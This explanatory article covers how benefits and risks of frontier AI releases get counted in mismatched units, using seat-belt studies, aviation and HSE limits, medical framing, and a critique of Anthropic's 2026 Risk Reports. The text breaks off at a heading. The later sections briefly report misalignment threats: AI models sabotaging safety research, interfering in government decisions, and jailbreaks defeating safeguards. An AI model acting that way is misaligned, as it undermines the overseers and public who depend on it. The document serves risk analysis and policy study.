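# Counting benefits across populations and risks per incident in arguments for deploying frontier AI

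## What it means to count benefits and risks in different units

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A company that releases one, or a government that permits the release, usually has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. Each benefit or risk in that comparison is counted per some unit of account, such as a query, a user, an incident, a model, a company or a whole society. Asymmetric aggregation means adding up one side of the comparison over a whole population while stating the other side per person, per event or per product. Typically the benefits appear as a total ("billions of dollars a year") and the risks as a rate ("one in a million"), but an argument can also total the harms and state the gains per person.

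### Where the comparisons appear

Three kinds of document make such comparisons or supply half of one. The first is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI in March 2024. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described four parts of a safety case for a frontier system: safety objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. None of the four parts covers benefits, which enter, if at all, through the choice of how much risk is acceptable. A safety case covers a single system, whereas a safety framework is a company's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all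 its frontier models.

Company release rationales are the reasons a developer publishes for putting a model on the market, whether in a risk report, an announcement or an accompanying technical document. They may present benefits and risks together, and the company chooses the units for both.

Policy cost-benefit analyses compare the effects of a rule or a public investment, usually in money. They are routine in government. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, for example, calls for an economic analysis of every proposed and final rule. Such analysis is harder for AI. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour weighing benefits alongside risks, and allow that large benefits might justify releasing even a high-risk system. But they find the benefits diffuse and difficult to predict, and some of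 them hard to compare with harms. A rise in national income, for instance, probably improves and lengthens lives, but there is no agreed way to compare it with expected deaths from a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they want risk managers to focus on the harms.

### From a rate to a total

Two formulas do most of the work of moving between units. The first gives the expected number of harms:

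expected harms = rate × exposure

Exposure is the number of people, uses or years to which the rate applies. A harm that occurs in one query per million has an expected count of 1 over a million queries and 1,000 over a billion.

The second gives the chance of at least one harm in *n* independent trials, each with probability *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each trial, the probability that it occurs at least once in a million trials is about 63%. In a billion trials, it is effectively 100%. When *n* × *p* is small, the expected number of harms nearly equals the probability of at least one. The two diverge as *n* × *p* grows because a probability cannot exceed one.

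The second formula assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but some queries to an AI model are riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for this by multiplying together each query's chance of causing no harm, (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and subtracting the product from one. They find that a few queries often account for much of the risk. Suppose that one query in a million always draws out dangerous instructions and the others never do. The average rate is still one in a million, but over those million queries the harm is certain, where the simple formula gave 63%. A test on a random thousand of them would miss the dangerous one 999 times in 1,000. Jones and colleagues put typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployment at billions a day, so this gap in scale is realistic. They propose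 estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, then extrapolating from the highest estimates. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

The other assumption is independence, which fails whenever many trials share a cause. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, which can raise the risk from systems already in use. In the extreme case, either all of a million trials cause harm or none do. The chance of any harm is then one in a million instead of 63%, but the expected number of harms is still one, because any harm would occur a million times. The first formula therefore still holds when trials are dependent, but the second can be badly wrong.

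### A billion users

A hypothetical model has a billion users, each of whom gains $50 a year from it and faces a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying because of it. A company could write that the model brings $50 billion in benefits a year at a risk of one in a million. Both figures are true, but they can't be compared directly because the benefit is a total for all users while the risk is for a single user.

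There are two ways to fix this. Multiplying the risk by the exposure gives $50 billion against 1,000 expected deaths. Dividing the benefit by the number of users gives $50 against a one-in-a-million chance of death, and comparing the two in money requires putting a price on that chance. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of a million people would pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $13 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Although $13 million is therefore slightly low by current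 practice, the benefits exceed the cost unless a statistical life is worth more than $50 million.

| Version | Yearly benefit | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | $50 billion | one-in-a-million chance of death |
| Matched, all users | $50 billion | 1,000 expected deaths, or $13 billion |
| Matched, one user | $50 | one-in-a-million chance of death, or $13 |
| Mismatched the other way | $50 | 1,000 expected deaths |

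The two matched versions must agree, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger. If the benefit per user is larger than the harm per user, it is still larger when both are multiplied by a billion. So a mismatch does not prove a conclusion wrong. Leaving aside moral objections to adding up harms across people, the release in this example passes the test in either unit, and a company that described it in mismatched units would have reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

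When benefits and risks are counted in different units, a reader cannot tell which is larger. If the benefit fell to $10 a user, the company could still write "$10 billion" against "one in a million", which looks about as lopsided as before. Per user, however, the comparison is $10 of benefit against $13 of harm, so the release would now do more harm than good.

### Evidence that the unit changes judgments

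The choice of units matters mainly if readers don't convert them in their heads, and a small experiment suggests that they don't. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported it in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. If trips are independent, those rates imply about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury over 40,000 trips, or roughly fifty years of driving.

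The 79 participants, mostly students, had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Of the 41 people who saw the single-trip figures, 4 expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. Among those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear one more. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group. Both groups later saw both presentations, and 80% of the participants found the lifetime argument more convincing.

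The study's design makes it hard to isolate the effect of the units. Participants read a statement that belts were not worth the trouble alongside the single-trip figures, and one that belts were important alongside the lifetime figures. Some of the difference may come from those statements.

A larger follow-up for the US road safety agency was less encouraging. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) divided 285 people into eight groups. Some heard or watched messages built on the lifetime odds of serious injury, and the rest got a drunk-driving film, a seat-belt film without risk figures, or no message. The lifetime messages improved several attitudes, and people who received them were more likely to report wearing belts. Observers in the car park saw belt use rise from 14.4% to 28.5% of participants, but the increase was at least as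 large among people who had seen no message. Schwalm and Slovic suspected that participants had noticed the attendant checking their belts, or that the questionnaire alone had made them think. More recent experiments on flood insurance, which used real payoffs and no slogans, have again found that people buy more protection when they see the same risk stated over 30 years instead of one. The unit seems to affect what people think of a risk, but its effect on what they do outside the laboratory is less certain.

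Slovic and colleagues also described why motorists and safety officials misunderstand each other about seat belts. The motorist thinks about one trip, on which a seat belt will almost certainly make no difference. The official thinks about the whole population of drivers, where a small rise in seat belt use is certain to save lives. The mismatched account of the billion-user model presents the benefits as the official would see them and the risk as the motorist would.

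### Equal expectations, different distributions

Matching the units does not capture the difference between scattered deaths and a single catastrophe. Suppose the billion-user model causes no scattered deaths but carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a single catastrophe that kills a million of its users. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000 a year and each user's risk is still one in a million, so the per-person comparison of $50 against $13 is unchanged.

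The two cases differ in the spread of outcomes. With 1,000 independent deaths, the toll would fall between about 900 and 1,100 in almost every year, and the company could monitor it, look for causes and withdraw the model. With the catastrophe, 999 years in 1,000 bring no deaths, so a clean record is very little evidence of safety; the chance that it happens within ten years is about 1%. Regulators of some other hazardous industries make this distinction by setting one limit for individual risk, the chance that one given person comes to harm, and another for societal risk, which includes the chance that many people come to harm at once. The value of a statistical life is little help in choosing between the two cases, because it reflects what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves and leaves open whether a million deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over a thousand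 years.

A risk acceptance criterion, the test a risk must pass before release, can give very different results for the two cases. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The catastrophe's probability is ten thousand times that limit. The 1,000 separate deaths do not breach it, because no single event kills more than one person.

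### Other ways the two sides can differ

Two figures in the same unit can still not be comparable if their baselines, the situations assumed without the release, differ. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to establish the risk of a harm without frontier models, and benefits need the same treatment. If a rival's model would have given each user $45 of the $50, the release adds only $5. A company uses two baselines if it credits itself with the full $50 but subtracts from its risks whatever rival models already make possible.

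A simpler error is to compare benefits and risks over different periods, such as ten years of benefits ($500 billion) and one year of risk. Another is to subtract offsetting amounts from only one side. If each user pays $20 a year for the model, their net gain is $30, and if its medical advice saves 400 people a year, the net death toll is 600. Either subtraction is reasonable, but an analyst who subtracts the lives saved and not the price users pay biases the comparison in favor of deployment.

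The categories on each side may also be uneven. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy documents from US states, found that they discussed risks in far less depth than benefits. For government services the counts were 30 (83%) for benefits and 17 (47%) for harms, and for agriculture the documents mentioned no risks. These counts measure attention, not the size of the benefits or risks, so they cannot show that the states got the balance wrong. They do show how an imbalance can arise before anyone calculates the size of either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace such choices to the planning stage, which settles what kinds of impact to emphasise, whom to involve and how to measure success. Of the standards they draw on, the general standard ISO 31000 treats risk as covering opportunities as well as losses, while the safety standard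 ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only harm.

Within weeks of launching a model, a company can measure how many people use it, but it can only forecast the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Benefits can be speculative too, as when a developer counts future cures. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how likely a specific system is to help cure cancer.

Finally, the people who gain may not be the people at risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. Someone who has never used a model can still die in an attack that one made possible. This is the only difference that breaks the rule about scaling, because the benefit and the risk are no longer multiplied by the same number of people. If the one-in-a-million risk falls on all eight billion people and the $50 goes only to the billion users, we would expect 8,000 deaths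 a year. At $13 million each, those deaths cost $104 billion, more than twice the total benefit of $50 billion, even though each user still gains $50 against a risk valued at $13.

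## How aviation, nuclear safety and medicine keep both sides in the same units

Aviation and industrial safety regulators and medical researchers worked with rates and totals long before frontier AI existed. Of these fields, only medicine routinely reports benefits alongside harms. Aviation and industrial safety rules mostly limit harm alone, and regulators account for benefits when they decide how much harm to tolerate.

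### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known safety limit applies to a single failure condition, a dangerous state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all pitch control. If the condition would kill two or more people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes it as catastrophic and expects it to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde.

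They started from the whole aircraft. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and attributed roughly 10% of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. Catastrophic system failures of every kind, taken together, should therefore happen less than once per 10 million flight hours. Checking a design against that figure meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

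1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit for each condition is thus a share of the limit for the whole aircraft. Setting limits one condition at a time would have been dangerous. If 100 conditions each had a limit of one catastrophe per million flight hours, which sounds safe, together they could cause one every 10,000 flight hours, a hundred times the accident rate the regulators began with.

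The derivation does not account for the size of the fleet. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA also defines the limit in words that cover the whole fleet, saying that the condition is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. For a fleet of this size, the numerical limit roughly matches that definition for one condition, but not for 100 conditions together. The FAA cautions that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed under the full set of rules have had an acceptable record in service.

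A rate per flight hour measures harm in proportion to use. If air traffic doubles, expected accidents and the benefits of flying both roughly double.

No one could confirm a one-in-a-billion rate by testing, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a catastrophe requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so, the probability is one in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. The FAA wants manufacturers to look for anything that could undermine that assumption, such as a fire, a bird strike or a shared design error. It also generally forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

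### Limits for a person and limits for an accident

An airliner endangers mainly the people aboard, but a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor puts the same neighbours at risk every day, and one accident could kill many of them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, therefore has separate limits for individual risk and societal risk. The figures below come from HSE's 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The limits for individuals originated in HSE's earlier *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*.

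| What HSE limits | Highest tolerable frequency | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | person |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | person |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | industrial site |

Above these limits, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. An individual risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". In between, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines.

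The limits for individuals rest on fairness. Everyone has a claim to a certain level of protection, so large benefits to other people do not justify exposing someone to risk above the limit. The limit for accidents exists because a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept. HSE based it on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

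Regulators show societal risk on a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Suppose that accidents at a plant kill 10 or more people once in 1,000 years, 50 or more once in 4,000 years, and 100 or more once in 20,000 years. The plant's curve runs through those three points. It can never rise from left to right, because an accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. At 50 deaths, the plant's frequency of one in 4,000 exceeds HSE's limit of one in 5,000, so the plant fails. HSE sets its limit only at 50 deaths, and analysts have to extend it to other sizes of accident. A simple way is to keep deaths times frequency constant, which would allow an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years.

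A site can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a plant has 100,000 neighbours, and its only possible accident is expected once in 2,000 years and would kill 100 of them. If the neighbours are equally exposed, each has a one-in-two-million chance of dying in a given year, half the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But accidents with 50 or more deaths are two and a half times as frequent as HSE allows. An accident at an isolated plant with ten neighbours cannot kill 50 of them, but if each faces a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year, the risk to each is ten times the limit.

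Neither test limits the total number of deaths when they happen one at a time. The billion-user model with 1,000 scattered deaths a year would pass both, because each user's annual risk would be one in a million. The version with a single rare catastrophe would fail the accident test. This gap hardly matters for a chemical plant, because so few people live nearby. If 100,000 neighbours each faced the same one-in-a-million risk, there would be one death every ten years on average. For a product with a billion users, regulators would need a third limit, on total expected deaths.

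HSE's gas safety example shows the same gap on a smaller scale. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas use, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was one in 1,510,000. That is below the broadly acceptable level, but in a population of about 57 million it comes to nearly 40 deaths a year. The average also hid the higher risk to tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

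HSE also defines a "site" in a way that makes the accident limit hard to get around. A site includes all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one location, so the company cannot divide a plant into ten parts and claim the full allowance for each. A company with ten separate sites, however, gets ten allowances.

Writers can easily lose track of such units when they borrow a figure from another industry. Ziosi and colleagues give the thresholds for British nuclear plants as a risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million "per plant-year", but HSE applies the same two numbers to one person's risk in a year. For a plant with 100,000 neighbours, a limit of one in 10,000 per person would allow ten expected deaths a year, while one in 10,000 per plant, read literally, would allow one death in 10,000 years.

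Between the limits, HSE sometimes compares costs and benefits in money. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a precaution that prevented one death every 50 years was worth about £20,000 a year. HSE may favour safety by requiring a company to spend more than that, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. This comparison measures both the benefit and the cost of a precaution in pounds, but it leaves out the value of what the plant produces, which matters only as a reason to tolerate any risk at all.

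### Mismatched framing in medicine

A leaflet once told women that hormone replacement therapy cut the risk of colon cancer by 50% and raised the risk of breast cancer by six in a thousand. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* uses it to illustrate a common fault in medical writing. Mismatched framing usually means giving benefits as relative risks, or percentages of some starting level, and harms as absolute risks, or numbers of people affected. To compare the two, a reader needs the starting level, which is the risk without the treatment:

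absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

A 50% cut in colon cancer prevents six cases per thousand women only if 12 in a thousand would otherwise have developed it. According to Straight Statistics, the therapy prevented fewer colon cancers than it caused breast cancers. Putting both figures in the same units therefore reverses the impression the leaflet gave, at least if the two cancers are equally serious. The missing number here is the baseline risk, while in the example of the billion users it was the exposure.

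Leading medical journals have published studies with the same mistake. In *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*, Sedrakyan and Shih (2007) reviewed studies published in the BMJ, The Lancet and JAMA from 2004 to 2006. They found that one in three of the studies reporting both benefits and harms used different metrics for the two. They called their review brief and its results preliminary. Their count includes any difference in metric, so it does not show how often the mismatch made the treatment look better.

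Official advice to patients and doctors has not been much better. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* cites research that found mismatched reporting in about half of cancer screening guidelines. In one example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening recommendations, reported that examining the lower bowel by sigmoidoscopy reduced the risk of death by 59% and perforated the bowel in about one in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. From these figures, a patient can learn roughly how likely a perforation is, but not how likely they were to die without screening.

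### A table with one denominator

In June 2021, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines had to decide whether to keep recommending mRNA COVID-19 vaccines for young people. Doctors had reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose. Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*, published the committee's comparison, which gave every figure per million second doses. The benefits covered 120 days, and the harms were cases that began within a week of the dose. Some of the figures were:

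| Per million second doses | Males 12–17 | Females 12–17 | Males 30 and over | Females 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations prevented | 215 | 183 | 4,598 | 3,484 |
| Intensive care admissions prevented | 71 | 38 | 1,242 | 707 |
| Deaths prevented | 2 | 1 | 700 | 347 |
| Myocarditis cases expected | 56–69 | 8–10 | 3–4 | 1 |

The committee concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks in every group. The comparison is closest for boys aged 12 to 17, which a single total for all ages would have hidden. Because the benefits and risks share a denominator, readers can also check the conclusion. Among confirmed myocarditis patients under 30, 96% were hospitalised, so vaccinating a million boys would cause at most about 66 hospitalisations for myocarditis and prevent 215 for COVID-19. None of the hospitalised myocarditis patients whose outcome was known had died.

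The table still has weaknesses. The benefits depend on how much virus was circulating in late May 2021. If infections had fallen to a third of that level, the vaccine would have prevented about as many hospitalisations among boys as it caused cases of myocarditis. The table also counts the benefits of both doses but only the myocarditis cases that followed the second, and about a quarter of reported cases followed the first. If that proportion held for boys, including those cases would raise the upper estimate from 69 to about 90. That is still less than half of the 215 hospitalisations prevented, so this correction would not have changed the committee's conclusion.

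Gargano and colleagues did not count wider effects, such as slower spread of the virus and fewer disruptions to school, among the benefits in the table. The committee considered those effects separately. If the table had included them, it would have compared benefits to the whole community with harms to vaccinated people.

### Proposals for numerical AI limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed something similar to the aviation approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits the risk itself. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised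 companies to set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Like the Concorde regulators, a company following this advice would start from a tolerable level of harm and work down to something its engineers can check. However, a cap on what one model may add does not limit the total. If ten companies each release a model that uses up its allowance, the combined increase could be about ten times the cap. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit, one in ten million a year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, also applies to a single system. It is strict by industrial standards, because the simple extension of HSE's limit would allow such an event once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often. To follow the aviation method fully, regulators would have to decide how much risk to tolerate from all frontier models together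 and then divide it among them.

Two years later, in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues contrasted the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power with frontier AI, where developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, found that the safety frameworks companies have published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul use phrases too imprecise to enforce consistently. One example is "meaningful uplift", which means that a model noticeably improves someone's chance of, say, building a biological weapon.

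### What does not carry over to AI

Dividing a tolerable total risk among all of a model's queries leaves a very small limit for each one. If a model answers a billion queries a day and society tolerates one catastrophe from it in 5,000 years, the average risk per query must stay below about one in 1.8 quadrillion. Safety tests with thousands of queries cannot show that the risk is anywhere near that low. Aircraft engineers face a similar problem and solve it by multiplying the known failure rates of independent parts. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for severe harms. Their safeguards may not be independent either, since a single jailbreak can work on every copy of a model at once. A jailbreak that gets past the only barrier to a catastrophic misuse is also the kind of single failure that aviation rules generally forbid.

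The division by 100 assumes that engineers can list the ways an aircraft might fail catastrophically. An airliner has a defined range of operating conditions, and its manufacturer examines each function for possible failures. A general-purpose model has no such list, and its users keep finding new uses for it. The number of "failure conditions" for a model would be a guess, and the limit for each would depend on that guess.

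Aviation has a precedent for handling risks that nobody can quantify. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. Capability thresholds and mandatory safeguards could serve the same purpose for AI, but meeting them would not show that the risk is below any particular number.

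Public authorities set the risk limits for aircraft and chemical plants, and ministers answered to Parliament for the risk they accepted at Canvey Island. Frontier AI companies choose their own thresholds, although they profit from release and much of the risk falls on other people. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the limits, but no regulator has yet set a maximum probability of catastrophe for frontier models. California law uses a figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, which is close to HSE's 50 deaths, but it sets no maximum yearly frequency.

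## Anthropic's Risk Reports: a published weighing of benefits against risks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its own risk limits, as other frontier companies do. It has also promised to explain publicly whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and did so in February and August 2026. In both explanations, the comparison is uneven in scope, because Anthropic counts the benefits of its whole existence as a leading AI company but rates only the risks of catastrophe, one type of threat at a time. Neither explanation gives a total for the benefits or the risks, so this imbalance differs from the one in the example of the billion users, where a large total is set against a small rate.

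### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, along with any internal models that pose significant further risks. It has to include:

- a risk assessment for each threat, meaning the absolute risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards
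- an overall risk assessment
- a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether Anthropic believes that the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

The policy sets no unit, period or minimum size for the benefits. Anthropic refers in the policy's introduction to benefits "to the world", so the relevant population is presumably everyone. The policy also gives no method for combining the separate threats into an overall assessment.

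Anthropic has to analyse the benefits more fully only if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems pose risks anyway. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must also approve the report.

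Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 (2026) describe changes to capability thresholds and outside review but mention no changes to the risk-benefit determination. Anthropic says version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. The August report's list of policy changes since the previous report does not include the determination.

### What each side counts

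Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 weighs benefits against risks in a single paragraph. Anthropic believes that the risks are low for each of its priority threats, with a caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. It concludes that its development and deployment to date pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit from being at the frontier. It can put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as the life sciences. It can work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to adopt. And it can inform governments and the public about AI more credibly than an outsider could. The evidence is mostly a list of activities. The few numbers include a 70–75% discount for non-profit organisations and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used certain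 research tools over 28 days. Anthropic does not estimate the value of any of these benefits.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic counts | Valuable uses, safety practices, public information | Catastrophes from a few types of threat |
| Over whom | The world | The world |
| Period | To date, plus future opportunities | Current models, with no period for most ratings |
| Baseline | What the rest of the AI industry would provide | For each threat, both the risk in absolute terms and the risk added to that from other developers |
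| Numbers | A few counts, no total | Ratings in words, with some estimates for biological weapons in August |

This weighing is stricter than a typical release announcement in two respects. Anthropic states that its risk assessment covers the company's activities as a whole, so the risk isn't made to look smaller by being stated per query or per user. It also tries to count only benefits beyond those of the industry. In the billion-user example, this would mean claiming the $5 that the release adds, not the full $50. If Anthropic compares those added benefits with absolute risk, the difference in baselines works against the company.

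Anthropic's separate *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more numbers. For example, security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and a health team in Burkina Faso used it to build dashboards that flagged 25,000 pneumonia cases. These figures measure what people did with Claude, not how much less they would have done without it, so a comparison using the stricter baseline could not include them directly.

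### Harms outside the ratings

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The February report rates four such risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two categories of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it studies other harms, including self-harm, users' delusions, cyberattacks and effects on jobs, but it does not rate them in the report.

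Anthropic focuses on a few risks because, it argues, this produces better safeguards than spreading effort over many. It chooses them by their likelihood and potential damage, how much AI adds to the danger, and whether the scenario is plausible in light of history. That is a good way to set priorities for safety research, but a weaker reason for leaving the other harms out of a "societal" cost-benefit test, where small harms to many people can add up to a large total. In the report, Anthropic itself defines expected damages as the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all potential harms.

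The omission matters more because Anthropic counts some of its work on these same harms as a benefit:

| Subject | Among the benefits | Among the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Research on how AI affects the labour market | Job losses not rated |
| Users' well-being | Safeguards that improve it | Self-harm and delusions not rated |
| Cybersecurity | Restricting a model with strong hacking skills to defenders (August) | No separate rating for cyberattacks |
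| Other AI developers | Safety practices that they might adopt | Faster progress at those companies treated as a caveat |

A factory owner would make the same mistake by listing the chimney's filters as a benefit and leaving out the smoke. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's research also helps people deal with harms from other companies' models. But a safeguard against harm from Claude is a benefit only compared with a Claude that lacks it, and on that baseline the remaining harm should be counted among the risks.

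In the last row, both effects operate through rival companies. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may help rivals advance, because rivals can learn from its methods, train their own systems on Claude's outputs, or attract investment encouraged by its success. It is unsure whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress would raise risk by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, but it might lower risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic therefore treats acceleration as a "meaningful" caveat to its low ratings without rating it. Leaving it unrated is defensible when even the direction of the effect is unknown. However, Anthropic does count other developers' adoption of its safety practices as a benefit, although whether they will adopt them is also uncertain.

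Anthropic also looks further ahead when it counts benefits than when it rates risks. It counts the future opportunities that come from staying at the frontier, which requires it to keep building stronger models. Its risk ratings describe the models that exist at the time of each report. Later reports will rate later models, but by then Anthropic will be counting the opportunities that come after those models.

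### Adding up ratings made of words

The policy calls for an overall risk assessment, but in February Anthropic said only that the risk from each priority threat was low. Several low risks may not add up to a low total, which is why aviation regulators derived the limit for each failure condition from a limit for the whole aircraft.

Anthropic's ratings for its four threats are harder to add up, because the threats are not independent. Anthropic measures sabotage partly by how much it raises the chance of the other catastrophes. In its example, sabotage that raised that chance by half would have about half the expected harm of the other threats combined. Anyone adding the ratings would first have to check whether those for the other threats already include that increase.

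Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is more systematic about one threat, misalignment. A model is misaligned when it reasons or acts in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the report's argument in detail. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. The main models concerned are Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model the report calls Model 2.

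The report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or interfering with decisions in major governments. It divides the risk from these pathways into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part,

risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

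The three results add up to the risk from the eight pathways. The total must also include any pathways missing from the list and misalignment that someone creates on purpose. In principle, then, Anthropic is estimating a total over all uses of the models, which is the right kind of quantity to compare with benefits to society. But it fills in the formula with words:

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's judgment |
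|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm low; catastrophic harm likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely if severe; catastrophic harm somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm low, with less confidence; catastrophic harm likely to be mitigated |
| Pathways not on the list | The list is sufficient |
| Created on purpose | Risk low |

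A part of the risk that is "low" and "likely to be mitigated" could reasonably be rated "very low", because only the small share of harm that safeguards miss would remain. But adding the parts together can push the total above "low". Suppose "low" means up to 1,000 expected deaths and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. Three parts at that limit before safeguards would then contribute 200 expected deaths each, or 600 together. If the risk from deliberate misalignment were also at the limit, it would add 1,000, bringing the total to 1,600.

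Anthropic wrote that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low". That can be true of the eight pathways on their own, but misalignment risk as a whole cannot be "very low" if the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low", because a sum of harms cannot be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz made the same objection.

He also thinks the result depends partly on intuition, because no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The labels are also easy to mix up. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026), the technical document published with those models, gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In August it rated misalignment risk "low". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that AI companies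 do not make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

### Why the rating rose

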